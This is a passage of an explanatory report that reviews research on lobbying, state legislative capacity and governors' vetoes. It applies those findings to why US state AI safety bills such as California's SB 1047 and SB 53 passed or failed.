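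These results describe attempts to change policy, and the policy already in place may reflect earlier lobbying. The political scientist Martin Gilens's work also gives reason for caution, since he found that the positions of leading interest groups influence which policies the government adopts. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles his finding with these results by arguing that total spending cancels out while the views of a few entrenched groups still count. But Baumgartner and colleagues had tested for the influence of prominent groups, using *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organisations. The number of listed groups on a side did not predict success, and listed groups opposed each other on 17 issues. A famous trade association's opposition to an AI bill is therefore weak evidence that the bill will fail.

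The administration's position had the largest estimated effect, though the estimate is based on few cases. Policy changed significantly within two years on seven of the twelve issues where the administration sought change, and on one of the eighteen where it defended current policy. The estimate may also partly reflect presidents choosing issues where they expect to succeed. It covers only what happened after the administration took a side, so it can't show whether lobbyists influenced that choice.

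### Opposition and support in state legislatures

Federal lobbying reports list the bills an organisation lobbied on, but researchers have to find out separately whether it supported or opposed them. Some states require lobbyists to disclose their positions. Wisconsin also requires them to upload supporting documents such as memos, according to a chart of state rules by the New York watchdog group Reinvent Albany (2026).

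Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used lobbying records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. They found that lobbying by organised interests predicted what happened to bills, and that opposition predicted it better than support. Lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it did not sway the votes of legislators on the committees that handled each bill.

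This result is a reason not to judge lobbying on AI bills by vote counts. When a leader keeps a bill off the floor, as with Florida's SB 482, the recorded votes don't show what stopped it. The result also weakens the idea that companies buy votes one by one. It doesn't rule out a deal with a single chair or speaker, which would take fewer favours and could matter more.

The records do not prove that opposition caused the failures. If groups register against bills that leaders already plan to drop, opposition will predict failure without contributing to it. If groups save their effort for bills likely to pass, the data will understate their influence. Butler and Miller cite some studies that found lobbying affected final policy outcomes, including Grasse and Heidbreder's 2011 study, also on Wisconsin, and others that found little effect.

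*CHORUS*, a 2024 dataset, covers interest groups' recorded positions in 17 states that differ in party control, industries and legislative professionalism. Researchers can use it to test whether the pattern from three states holds elsewhere and to map which groups lobby together.

California legislators may introduce a bill written by an outside organisation, and the official bill analysis then usually lists that organisation as a "sponsor". Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) uses these analyses from 1993 to 2014 and finds that outside organisations sponsored 40 percent of the bills introduced and over 60 percent of those that became law. These shares imply that sponsored bills became law more than twice as often as other bills.

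Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when Kroeger compared them with unsponsored bills that were similar in other measured respects. But a sponsor can choose a winnable bill and a capable legislator to carry it, and researchers can't observe everything that goes into that choice. Legislators used fewer group-written bills as they gained experience, which fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy. SB 53 had three outside sponsors, but more than a third of California's bills are sponsored, so sponsorship alone doesn't explain why it succeeded.

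### Experiments on access

Money and access may be correlated only because politicians like to meet people who agree with them, and those people also give money. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) used random assignment to separate the effect of money from that of agreement. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The group approached the offices of all 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill.

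In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting. CREDO then requested the meetings, and the researchers randomly chose which requests would reveal that the attendees were donors. All the attendees were donors, so the offices differed only in whether they knew this. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when the office knew.

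Kalla and Broockman's experiment shows that a group can gain access by disclosing its members' donations. It doesn't show that access changes a legislator's position, and it covered only one group, one party and one bill. Kalla and Broockman note that offices may have taken the disclosure as a sign that CREDO cared a great deal about the issue. If so, a group without donors still could not send the same signal.

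The visitors had not necessarily given to the legislator they wanted to meet. Legislators may court people who have donated to others, or hope to keep their money from an opponent. Studies that compare legislators who received a donation with those who did not would miss this influence, because both groups may respond to the prospect of money. Kalla and Broockman liken such studies to police who judge guns unimportant in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. By the same reasoning, a large AI industry election fund could influence legislators who never receive its money or face its advertisements.

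### Experiments on persuasion

If access to legislators matters, it is presumably because people use it to change minds. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether lobbyists can do this, running four experiments in two state legislatures with three lobbyists on bills the lobbyists cared about. The lobbyists gave factual information to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers checked whether those legislators publicly backed the bill more often than others.

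The first experiment took place in a southern state with a part-time legislature and few staff, and covered 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed some members in person, and a staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus briefed others in the same way. Each briefing covered four bills. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills they were not briefed on, 13.5 percent after the veteran's briefing and 26.7 percent after the staffer's. Part of the staffer's lead came from a chance difference in the bills assigned, and adjusting for this left a gain of about 4 percentage points.

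The other three experiments took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature. A college's in-house lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association for colleges, emailed some legislators research on education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. Between 1.4 and 2.4 percent of legislators who received the college lobbyist's research did so, compared with 2.9 to 3.4 percent of those who did not receive it. In the trade association's experiment, nobody in either group tweeted.

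Information changed officials' positions when it came from a legislative staffer but not when it came from a lobbyist. This supports the view that officials discount what interested parties tell them. The evidence against lobbyists' influence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. The veteran's briefings covered only 96 legislator-bill pairs, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points. An email asking for a tweet is also a mild form of lobbying.

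Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments that suggest the effect of lobbying depends on who makes the pitch and where. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although calls from constituents may have. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbyists raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points when they took legislators' staff to dinner to make their pitch. The same pitch in the capitol building had no effect.

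These experiments differ from the fights over AI bills in two ways. All the lobbyists in them asked for support, so the experiments don't test lobbying against a bill, which Butler and Miller found more predictive. The northern experiments also left out party leaders. In one case the lobbyist was unwilling to leave contact with them to chance, which suggests he thought their decisions mattered most. Camp and colleagues therefore mostly measured lobbying's influence on ordinary members, while Butler and Miller's results suggest that the people who set the agenda matter more.

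The information in the experiments was also public or easy to find, such as how a grant programme worked. Officials can't check a frontier developer's claims about its unreleased models against public sources, so they may give those claims more weight or trust them less. If the staffer's success carries over to AI, a governor-appointed expert panel should be more persuasive than a company's lobbyists, but the evidence for this comes from one legislature's response to veterans' bills.

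### Why the numbers can mislead

Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 review in which more than three quarters of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or pointed the opposite way. One reason is that donors choose their recipients. Allies will vote with a company even if its money changed nothing, and a real effect can be hard to see in the data when companies give to undecided legislators.

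Suppose that, without lobbying, a 100-member chamber would pass an AI bill 55–45. A company gives money only to 20 weakly committed supporters of the bill and persuades 10 of them to vote no, so the bill fails 45–55. Half of the recipients voted the company's way, compared with 45 of the other 80 members, or 56 percent. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that the money did not help, although it caused the bill to fail.

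Similarly, Baumgartner and colleagues note that lobbying groups commit resources according to their chance of success and what their rivals are doing. A bill with no registered opposition may be popular, or opponents may think it too weak to fight. Heavy opposition often means that a bill could pass. The number of lobbyists on each side therefore reflects both how important people thought the bill was and how much pressure they put on it.

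Lobbying can also succeed by persuading a sponsor not to introduce a bill, which leaves no list of supporters and opponents to count. The federal study reduced this problem by including issues that lobbyists said they were working on, even if those issues had never become bills. The state records include only introduced bills, so they omit these successes.

Studies that record only whether a bill passes miss changes to its wording. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?*, the political scientist Conley describes "constructive lobbying", in which a group that dislikes a bill offers to help pass a modified version. The offer reassures legislators who might otherwise distrust the group's motives and information. If the group gets its changes and the bill passes, a pass-or-fail count treats the group as a losing opponent, or as a winning supporter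 if it has switched its recorded position.

A pass-or-fail study would be seriously misleading for AI bills, because it would count SB 53 and the RAISE Act as wins for their supporters even though each bill lost duties. A better measure would record what each group asked for and compare successive drafts with those requests. Idaho requires lobbyists to identify the items they lobbied on in spending bills, according to Reinvent Albany. That comes closer to recording requests, but it doesn't show what change each lobbyist wanted.

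### Opposition before a vote, and lobbying a governor

The best-supported expectation is that opposition to an AI safety bill will matter more than support while the bill is in the legislature. Federal and state studies of lobbying found this pattern using different methods, and it makes sense because opponents can stop a bill at any stage. A sponsor may therefore gain more from finding out what the speaker and committee chairs object to than from gathering more endorsements.

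These studies provide far less evidence about governors. Butler and Miller measured outcomes only through the legislature. Kalla and Broockman studied members of Congress, and Camp and colleagues studied state legislators. Kroeger's count of bills that became law includes the governor's decision but combines it with every earlier stage, so the better record of sponsored bills might come entirely from those earlier stages.

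An experiment on governors would be hard to run. Kalla and Broockman randomly divided 191 offices, but there are only 50 governors, and few of them have received an AI safety bill. Governors also leave no public record before deciding that is comparable to a legislator's cosponsorship, so researchers would struggle to detect a change of mind. If a governor demands amendments after meeting with a company, the meeting may have changed the governor's view, or the company may have sought out a governor who already agreed.

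The closest evidence on governors' influence is the president's effect in the federal study, but the size of that effect is a poor guide to theirs because their powers differ. Presidents command a large bureaucracy and can sometimes act without legislation. In one of the study's cases, Congress dropped a provision on cheaper AIDS drugs for Africa, and President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. Governors in some states can veto individual spending items. If governors did have an effect similar to the president's, an AI company would gain more by winning over one governor than by outspending its opponents in the legislature.

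## Statistical studies of part-time legislatures and staff

Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy implies that outside groups have most influence where legislators lack time and staff. State legislatures differ enough to test this. In 2025, New York paid its legislators $142,000 and New Hampshire paid $100, according to Ballotpedia's *Comparison of state legislative salaries* (2025). These differences may also help explain the fate of AI safety bills, because a legislature with few staff may be unable to write a technical bill, answer a company's objections to it or find time to pass it.

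### How researchers measure capacity

Most studies use political scientist Peverill Squire's index of legislative professionalism. *A Squire Index Update* (Squire 2023) compares each state legislature with Congress on legislators' pay, days in session and staff per legislator, then averages the three ratios. A legislature that matched Congress on all three would score 1. In 2021 the median state legislature paid 14 percent as much as Congress, met for 35 percent as many days and had 10 percent as many staff per member. Scores change slowly, with a correlation of 0.83 between those for 1979 and 2021.

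The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which surveys the states on pay and staffing, sorts legislatures into full-time, hybrid, and part-time groups, and places some states in "lite" versions of the full-time and part-time groups. According to NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), legislators spend the equivalent of 84 percent of a full-time job on their duties in full-time legislatures, 74 percent in hybrid ones, and 57 percent in part-time ones. These duties include campaigning and helping constituents.

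The nine states below range from 1st to 46th on Squire's index. The salaries come from Ballotpedia and the staff numbers from NCSL's 2021 census, which counted everyone employed while the legislature was in session.

| State | Squire score, 2021 (rank) | NCSL group | Annual pay, 2025 | Staff, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.732 (1st) | Full-time | $132,703 | 2,000–3,000 |
| New York | 0.699 (3rd) | Full-time | $142,000 | 2,000–3,000 |
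| Illinois | 0.331 (10th) | Full-time lite | $93,712 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Colorado | 0.269 (19th) | Hybrid | $47,561 | 300–499 |
| Florida | 0.236 (25th) | Hybrid | $29,697 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Connecticut | 0.233 (26th) | Hybrid | $43,600 | 300–499 |
| Texas | 0.215 (27th) | Hybrid | $7,200 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Virginia | 0.149 (38th) | Hybrid | $18,000 (senators) | 500–999 |
| Utah | 0.101 (46th) | Part-time lite | $301 per session day | 100–299 |

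Colorado's figure applies to legislators whose terms began in 2025. Pay for its House members rises to $50,802 in January 2027, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2026).

A single score can hide the component that matters most for a particular bill. Florida ranks 25th, although its legislature has more staff than Illinois's, and it rises to 11th when Squire leaves out session length. Virginia has more legislative staff than Connecticut or Colorado but scores lower than both. For this reason, Bowen and Greene argue that relying only on an index limits research. A review from the advocacy group Common Cause (2022) treats session length and staff as the measures of capacity, since salary has more to do with who serves. Staff is probably the most relevant component for a bill as technical as SB 53.

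### Who uses ready-made bills

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group in which companies and state legislators jointly draft bills for the legislators to introduce in their own states. Companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators paid $50. ALEC makes no campaign contributions, so its success shows fairly well what drafting and research can achieve without them.

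A leaked internal document listed 231 state laws from 1995 that ALEC attributed to its model bills. Hertel-Fernandez compared the totals for 49 states with a survey of legislators from the same year. The median state had passed three. His statistical model predicted about 14 such laws in the state where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two where they spent the largest. Among the most conservative states, it predicted that the least professional legislature would pass 11 more ALEC bills than the most professional one. Among the most liberal states, the predicted gap was only three, and that smaller gap could be due to chance.

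He then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Slightly more than half had introduced or sponsored an ALEC bill. Legislators who held no committee leadership posts took about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35 and 10 percent. Committee leaders usually have more staff and expertise. Differences between states can't explain the gap, because the comparison is between colleagues in the same state, but committee leaders may still differ from their colleagues in ambition or experience.

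Oregon legislator Gene Whisnant called ALEC "a great resource". When the legislature was out of session, his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week.

The study covers one organisation in one year, and ALEC compiled the list of laws itself, though Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the entries he checked to real legislation. There are also exceptions, such as Illinois, which had a more professional legislature than most states in the 1990s but passed 11 ALEC bills, among the highest totals. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin later used software to compare nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC model bills with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They traced 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones to the model bills.

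The implications for AI safety bills are unclear. ALEC's proposals mostly reduce regulation, and Hertel-Fernandez found no group of similar size drafting bills for the other side. But advocacy groups do draft AI safety bills, and a legislature short of staff might adopt their text as readily as a company's. Low capacity may therefore help whichever side has a usable draft and a friendly sponsor.

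The political scientist Lynda Powell, whose work Hertel-Fernandez cites, predicted that interest groups would have more influence in professional legislatures. A seat in a full-time legislature is worth more, so campaigns for it cost more and donors matter more. Hertel-Fernandez's argument concerns drafting help and Powell's concerns money, so they could both be right. If they are, an AI company would do better to spend on elections in a full-time legislature like California's, and on briefings and draft amendments in a part-time one like Utah's.

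### Copied text

Legislatures also copy from each other. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, collected the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014. They compared each state's bill with those of earlier adopters and recorded how similar it was to the closest match.

Their measure, cosine similarity, depends on how often each word appears. Suppose one bill uses "report" twice and "audit" once, while another uses "report" twice and "fine" once. Multiplying the counts for each word and adding the results gives 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 4. Dividing by the sizes of both lists of counts, √5 each, gives 4/5, or 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is high although only one bill mentions an audit. Cosine similarity detects borrowed wording well, but it could miss the loss of a bill's most important duty.

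The average similarity score was 63. Hansen and colleagues first modelled whether a state adopted a policy, then how much text it borrowed. They predicted a score about 21 points lower in California, the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, the least. The gap was 14 points when they used Bowen and Greene's index instead of Squire's. The pattern held whether or not they found a model bill circulated by an interest group. A model bill raised similarity by about nine points.

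Staff spending looked like the main reason, but the evidence is shaky. Taken alone, an extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a copying score 4.8 points lower. Longer sessions and higher pay were also associated with less copying, but neither had a clear effect once the model included staff spending. The staff effect was itself no longer statistically significant in a version of the model that made weaker assumptions about the data.

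Copying can cause a veto directly. Missouri's Governor Jay Nixon vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Copying can also weaken a law that passes. Jansa said in Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) that organ donor registration policies were about 12 percent less successful when states had copied them. But well-staffed legislatures copy too. New York's is one of the best staffed in the country, and its AI safety law borrows heavily from SB 53. A state can also copy to give companies the same rules everywhere.

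### Term limits and contrary findings

Term limits might have effects similar to a lack of staff, because they leave legislators less time to learn a subject. In a 2015 article for the London School of Economics, Garrett and Jansa reported that, on two issues they studied, states drew on interest groups' model bills more than on other states' laws. They also found that states with term-limited legislators borrowed more language. Hansen and colleagues examined 12 policies and estimated an effect of term limits in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

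Hertel-Fernandez's results offer indirect evidence on turnover. If new legislators rely more on bills drafted by outsiders, legislatures with high turnover should too. But he measured committee posts rather than length of service, and a long-serving legislator may have no post.

Several earlier studies found no link between professionalism and innovation, or found that more professional legislatures innovated less. Hansen and colleagues suggest this may be because a well-staffed legislature can copy a law quickly and correct it later, which makes copying easier. Most research also covers policies that spread successfully, so it is a poor guide to bills that died in the first state to consider them.

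### Does weak capacity sink AI safety bills?

There are reasons to expect that a legislature's professionalism affects whether its AI safety bills survive. Squire reports in a review of recent research that more professional legislatures introduce more bills on scientific subjects and adopt more complex regulation, and that governors veto fewer of their bills. A legislature that sits for most of the year can also hold out longer in bargaining with a governor.

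But bills in general don't fare better in well-staffed legislatures. According to State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*, full-time legislatures enacted an average of 11.8 percent of the bills introduced in 2021, compared with 34.1 percent for part-time ones. Full-time legislators had 7.9 staff each, compared with 1.7 for part-time legislators. The staffing gap per bill was much smaller because full-time legislatures handled almost four times as many bills. They had one staff member for every 4.5 bills, compared with one for every 6.2 in part-time legislatures.

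The AI safety bills are weak evidence for the claim. The three states with AI safety laws have the three highest scores of the nine, and Utah, which has the lowest, dropped its bill. But California has the highest score in the country, and the governor vetoed its first AI safety bill. Two of the five bills therefore failed, so even if capacity had no effect, there would be a 40 percent chance that Utah's bill was one of them.

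Adding the automated-decision and mixed bills on the survival scale brings the total to 11. In full-time legislatures, three of the four bills became law and remain on the books. Elsewhere, two of seven did (Connecticut's SB 5 and Colorado's SB 26-189). A gap at least this large in favour of full-time legislatures would occur by chance about one time in five. Even that overstates the evidence, because some of the 11 bills are successors to others on the list and so are not independent.

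The case histories are also evidence against capacity as the explanation. California had much the same legislature when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 as when he signed SB 53 a year later. Connecticut's legislature remained a hybrid while SB 2 failed twice and SB 5 passed. Capacity barely changed in either state, so it can't explain why the outcomes changed, although it may explain why sponsors could keep returning with new versions.

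Florida's legislature has plenty of staff but little time. Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions* lists a limit of 60 calendar days, and SB 482, which had passed the Senate, died in the House on the last day. A short session makes it easier for a speaker to stop a bill by waiting, but a bill that leaders want can still pass. Colorado's legislators rushed SB 26-189 through just before their session ended on 13 May 2026 (NCSL, *2026 Legislative Session Calendar*). They had also returned in August 2025 for a special session on the budget and AI (NCSL, *2025 Legislative Session Calendar*).

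Other differences between the states make the comparison harder still:

- Party control. Utah is the only state of the four with an AI safety bill that has a part-time legislature, and also the only one that Republicans govern. The White House that opposed its bill was Republican too. No analysis of these four states can separate the effect of staff from that of party.
- AI companies. Several of the largest frontier developers have their headquarters in California. They bring tax revenue and technical expertise to the state, but they also give its governor more to lose from a rule they dislike.
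- Size and wealth. Squire's five most professional legislatures are all in states with large populations, and his five least professional are all in small ones. A large state can afford more staff, and companies are less able to threaten to leave its market.

The sample would have to be much larger to help. Suppose the true success rate were 60 percent in full-time legislatures and 30 percent elsewhere. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 42 bills in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, before adjusting for factors such as party or wealth.

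Counting bills also leaves out states where nobody introduced one. Given Squire's evidence on scientific subjects, legislative capacity may matter most in determining whether a state produces a serious AI safety bill at all. Testing this would require comparing all 50 states. Among introduced bills, weak capacity is at most a minor explanation for failure, and it explains none of the vetoes well.

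### Substitutes for staff

Legislators who lack specialist staff can get help elsewhere. Even California's legislators, who have more than 2,000 staff, did so for SB 53, which drew on an expert report that the governor had asked academics to write. General legislative staff can draft a clause on incident reporting, but they may not know which incidents are worth reporting.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) searched every state for AI study committees and found them in 31, of which 18 had published reports. It cites work by Parinandi and colleagues, who found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have caused this, or states already keen to regulate may have created them sooner. The 18 reports emphasised benefits over risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. Committees that produce such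 reports could help legislatures write rules on government use of AI but leave them poorly prepared to debate catastrophic risk.

Legislators in different states also collaborate. Senator Maroney of Connecticut and the sponsors of the Colorado and Virginia bills on automated decisions took part in a multistate working group on AI policy. Their bills had similar aims and structures but different outcomes. The group could share the work of drafting, but each sponsor still had to deal with a different governor.

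In 2013, the Virginia legislator Patrick Hope said that progressive colleagues had sponsored ALEC bills because they had too few staff to check the text and had heard only one side. Similarly, a sponsor who relied on a single advocacy group to draft an AI safety bill could learn of a problem in the text only when companies raised it with the governor.

A legislator who specialises in AI may be the cheapest substitute for expert staff. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so he could build on the first bill when he worked on the second. Maroney likewise brought AI bills in successive years. A specialist can judge drafts from both advocates and companies, and so depends less on either. But the legislature loses that knowledge when the specialist leaves, and California, Colorado and Florida all have term limits.

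## Statistical studies of governors' vetoes

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though California has the most professional legislature in the country, so explaining vetoes requires evidence about governors as well as legislatures. Political scientists have counted how many bills governors veto and how many of the governors' own proposals become law. These counts can't explain a governor's decision on a particular AI bill, but they show which circumstances give governors more influence over legislation.

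### How often governors use the veto

Governors sign most of the bills they receive. According to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, state legislatures considered 191,600 bills in their 2025–26 sessions and sent fewer than 19,000 to governors, who vetoed 4.4 percent of those. About a fifth of the states were still in session when MultiState counted.

The governors of California and New York veto a much larger share of bills. *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (2025), by Micheli, a lobbyist who keeps statistics on the California Legislature, gives Newsom's decisions for each year. In New York, Hochul reportedly vetoed 141 of 853 bills in 2025. A year later, Clark's *Full list* (2026) counted 21 vetoes in a single batch of 61 bills.

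| Governor | Period | Bills decided | Vetoes | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | 2019–2025 | 6,641 | 931 | 14.0% |
| Newsom | 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| Newsom | 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |
| Hochul | 2025 | 853 | 141 | 16.5% |
| Hochul | One batch, November 2026 | 61 | 21 | 34.4% |

Of the 11 AI bills on the survival scale, eight reached a governor, and governors vetoed two. Four of those eight were AI safety bills, and governors vetoed one. If each of the four had faced the 14 percent veto risk of an average bill on Newsom's desk, the chance of at least one veto would still have been 45 percent. These cases therefore don't show that governors treat AI safety bills more harshly than other bills. The bills are also prominent ones rather than a random sample, so their 25 percent veto rate can't be generalized to all AI bills.

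The average bill is a poor comparison because many bills are routine. Bills passed at a similar time offer a closer one. CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed about 18 percent of the nearly 1,000 bills that legislators passed in the final days of the 2024 session, a group that included SB 1047. This implies that he vetoed about 5 percent of the 200 or so that reached him earlier. Lateness itself may not cause vetoes, since the most disputed bills usually take longest to negotiate.

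### What predicts vetoes

Scholarly explanations of presidential vetoes emphasise either the individual president, including personality and strategy, or circumstances that would constrain anyone in the job, such as an opposition majority or an approaching election. The states offer many more chief executives to compare. *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?* (Klarner and Karch, 2008) tested both explanations on 48 states from 1971 to 2002. Governors' formal powers, the party make-up of the legislature and the electoral cycle all helped to explain veto activity, while the evidence for individual influences was weaker. Klarner and Karch concluded that governors who face similar constraints will behave similarly.

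That conclusion is about how many bills governors veto. Two governors whose circumstances both predict 150 vetoes among 1,000 bills might each veto 150 but choose entirely different ones. A governor's own opinion of AI regulation could therefore determine whether an AI bill is vetoed without changing the annual total.

Kenneth Mayer, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, calls divided government, in which different parties control the governorship and the legislature, "the biggest driver of the number of vetoes". California's history is consistent with this. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli 2025) reports that the state's veto rate averaged 17.4 percent over 42 years. The highest rate, 35 percent, came under Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican who faced a Democratic legislature. The lowest, just over 1 percent, came during Jerry Brown's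 first period in office, when Democrats held both branches. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two governors differed in more than party.

In Arizona, for example, Democratic governor Katie Hobbs had vetoed 151 bills from a Republican legislature by 23 June 2026, according to *The Veto Queen is back* (Buchanan, 2026). They included restrictions on food assistance and two bills connected with the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. *How divided government shaped Arizona's 2026 session* (Gerard, 2026) reported that lawmakers introduced a record number of bills that year and that a smaller share succeeded. Even so, Hobbs did not break her own veto record.

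MultiState reaches the opposite conclusion about divided government. Its ranking shows the highest veto rates in Colorado and California, where Democrats control both branches. But it gives Arizona a rate of just 0.46 percent, apparently as a share of all bills introduced. At that rate, Hobbs's 151 vetoes would imply nearly 33,000 Arizona bills, a sixth of the national total. The ranking is therefore too unreliable to overturn the earlier research. Such an error would affect the national figure less, since adding all of Hobbs's vetoes would raise it only from 4.4 to about 5.2 percent.

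Party explains only part of the AI record, because only one of the two AI vetoes, Youngkin's, came under divided government.

Reelection doesn't easily explain these two vetoes either, because neither governor could seek another consecutive term. Ambition for higher office might matter more. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?* (2026) describes Newsom as widely expected to run for president. In 2025 the same outlet asked whether he would veto more bills to build a moderate image. His veto rate fell that year to 13.4 percent, below the state's ten-year average of 15 percent, according to Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025).

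This is a weak test because ambition could change which bills a governor rejects without changing how many. Ambition could also make signing a bill more attractive. Newsom devoted his first signing ceremony of 2026 to 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI.

### Budgets, policy bills and short sessions

Governors can't introduce or pass laws themselves, so one measure of their power is how many of their requests legislators grant. In *The Power of American Governors*, Kousser and Phillips (2012) tracked 1,088 proposals from governors' State of the State addresses in 28 states. Legislatures passed 41 percent and enacted a compromise on another 18 percent. Using budget data from every state over 20 fiscal years, they also found that each dollar of change a governor proposed in total spending or revenue produced about 70 cents of change in the final budget.

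Governors do better on budgets than on policy bills because both sides need a budget deal. A state must pass a new budget every year or two, and in many states the government shuts down if it doesn't. When a policy bill fails, the old law stays in place, so legislators who like the old law can ignore the governor. In 2006, New Hampshire's governor, John Lynch, asked for ethics reform. Republican legislators passed a version that restricted volunteers in the executive branch while letting lobbyists keep buying legislators unlimited meals. Lynch threatened a veto, but he wanted a law more than the legislators did, so he signed a compromise that placed only minor limits on the meals.

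Kousser and Phillips find that governors struggle to pass policy bills, and they attribute an advantage to the side that can live with current law. With most AI safety bills, that advantage belongs to the governor, because the sponsors want a new law and the governor may be content without one. Kousser and Phillips's finding is therefore compatible with governors being very good at stopping policy bills.

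Short sessions weaken legislatures when delay is costly. Kousser and Phillips (2007), in *The Roots of Executive Power*, describe budget talks as a "staring match" in which governor and legislature take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. Each round of delay makes a share worth less. A legislature with a patience of 0.8 values 50 cents in the next round the same as 40 cents now. If the legislature makes the first offer, its share is:

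(1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *l* × *g*)

Here *g* is the governor's patience and *l* is the legislature's. If both are 0.9, the legislature gets 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or 53 cents. If the legislature's patience falls to 0.8, it gets 0.1 ÷ 0.28, or 36 cents, and the governor gets 64 cents.

The governor gains nothing by refusing the 64 cents. In the next round, the governor could offer the legislature 29 cents. The legislature would accept, because waiting another round for 36 cents is worth only 0.8 × 36, or 29 cents, to it. The governor would keep 71 cents, which is worth 0.9 × 71, or 64 cents, today.

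Governors have full-time, well-paid jobs and lose little by waiting. Many legislators have other careers, and a veto can bring them back for an unpaid or poorly paid special session. An adviser to an Oregon governor told the researchers that, as a session went on, "the wait is in our favor".

Kousser and Phillips compared governors' proposed spending changes with the changes legislatures enacted, mostly for fiscal years 1989 to 2004. An extra dollar per resident in the governor's proposal was associated with an extra 86 cents in the enacted budget in states with part-time "citizen" legislatures and 46 cents in states with professional ones. After they adjusted for the economy, party strength and other factors, the figures fell to 79 and 29 cents. Each additional 100 days in session reduced the governor's influence by roughly 10 cents on the dollar. Salary and staff numbers had no clear effect.

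A close match between the governor's figures and the legislature's doesn't prove that the governor won, because both sides may be responding to the same forecast of tax revenue. Part-time legislatures may adopt the governor's figures because they lack forecasters of their own. The absence of a staff effect is evidence against this explanation and supports the one based on patience.

Patience did not seem to matter for ordinary legislation. Kousser and Phillips tracked the main proposals in governors' 1997 addresses and found that, on average, two per governor passed in roughly their original form. Legislative professionalism and divided government had no clear effect. Governors with stronger veto powers got fewer proposals through, which the researchers could not explain. They called the analysis exploratory, and it covered about 35 states in one legislative cycle. With the larger sample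 in their book, they found that governors did better on policy when the legislature shared their ideology or when the governors had political capital, which depends on popularity, credible veto threats and time left in office.

A short session is therefore less of a handicap for an AI safety bill than for a budget, at least in bargaining with the governor. Colorado in 2026 was an exception. Its 2024 automated-decision law was due to take effect on 30 June, so companies would have faced new duties if the legislature had done nothing. That deadline pressured opponents of the law to agree on a replacement, much as an expiring budget would.

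### Overrides

A legislature can enact a bill over the governor's objection only by overriding the veto. MultiState reports that 37 states require a two-thirds vote to do so, seven require three-fifths and six require a simple majority. Illinois requires three-fifths, while California, New York, Connecticut, Virginia, Utah, Florida and Colorado require two-thirds.

At the time of MultiState's count, only nine states had overridden any veto in the 2025–26 sessions. Kentucky's Republicans, who need only a simple majority, had overridden almost every veto by Andy Beshear, a Democrat. Kansas requires a two-thirds vote, but Republicans there had enough seats to override about two-thirds of the vetoes by Laura Kelly, also a Democrat. The Republican majorities in both states had little reason to protect a Democratic governor. California, New York, Colorado and Virginia had overridden no vetoes.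 In California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, Democrats have controlled both the legislature and the governorship throughout the AI debates.

This helps explain why a bill that passes almost unanimously can still fail after a veto. SB 53 first passed the California Senate 37–0, ten votes more than an override needs. If 11 of those senators abstained on an override, it would fail with 26 votes. A legislator can also vote for a popular bill and leave the governor to take the blame for rejecting it, but voting to override means helping to defeat the governor in public.

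Governors can discourage legislators from casting that second vote. They can help with a legislator's re-election campaign or appoint the legislator's allies to state jobs, according to Kousser and Phillips, and they can promise to sign bills that matter to individual members. In 2025, Newsom signed ten of the California legislator Caballero's bills and vetoed at least four, CalMatters reported. A legislator who needs the governor to sign that many bills each year has good reason not to vote to override a veto of a colleague's AI bill.

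An override also requires leaders who are willing to schedule the vote and a legislature that is in session. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about a month after legislators had finished their regular work, so an override would have meant calling them back.

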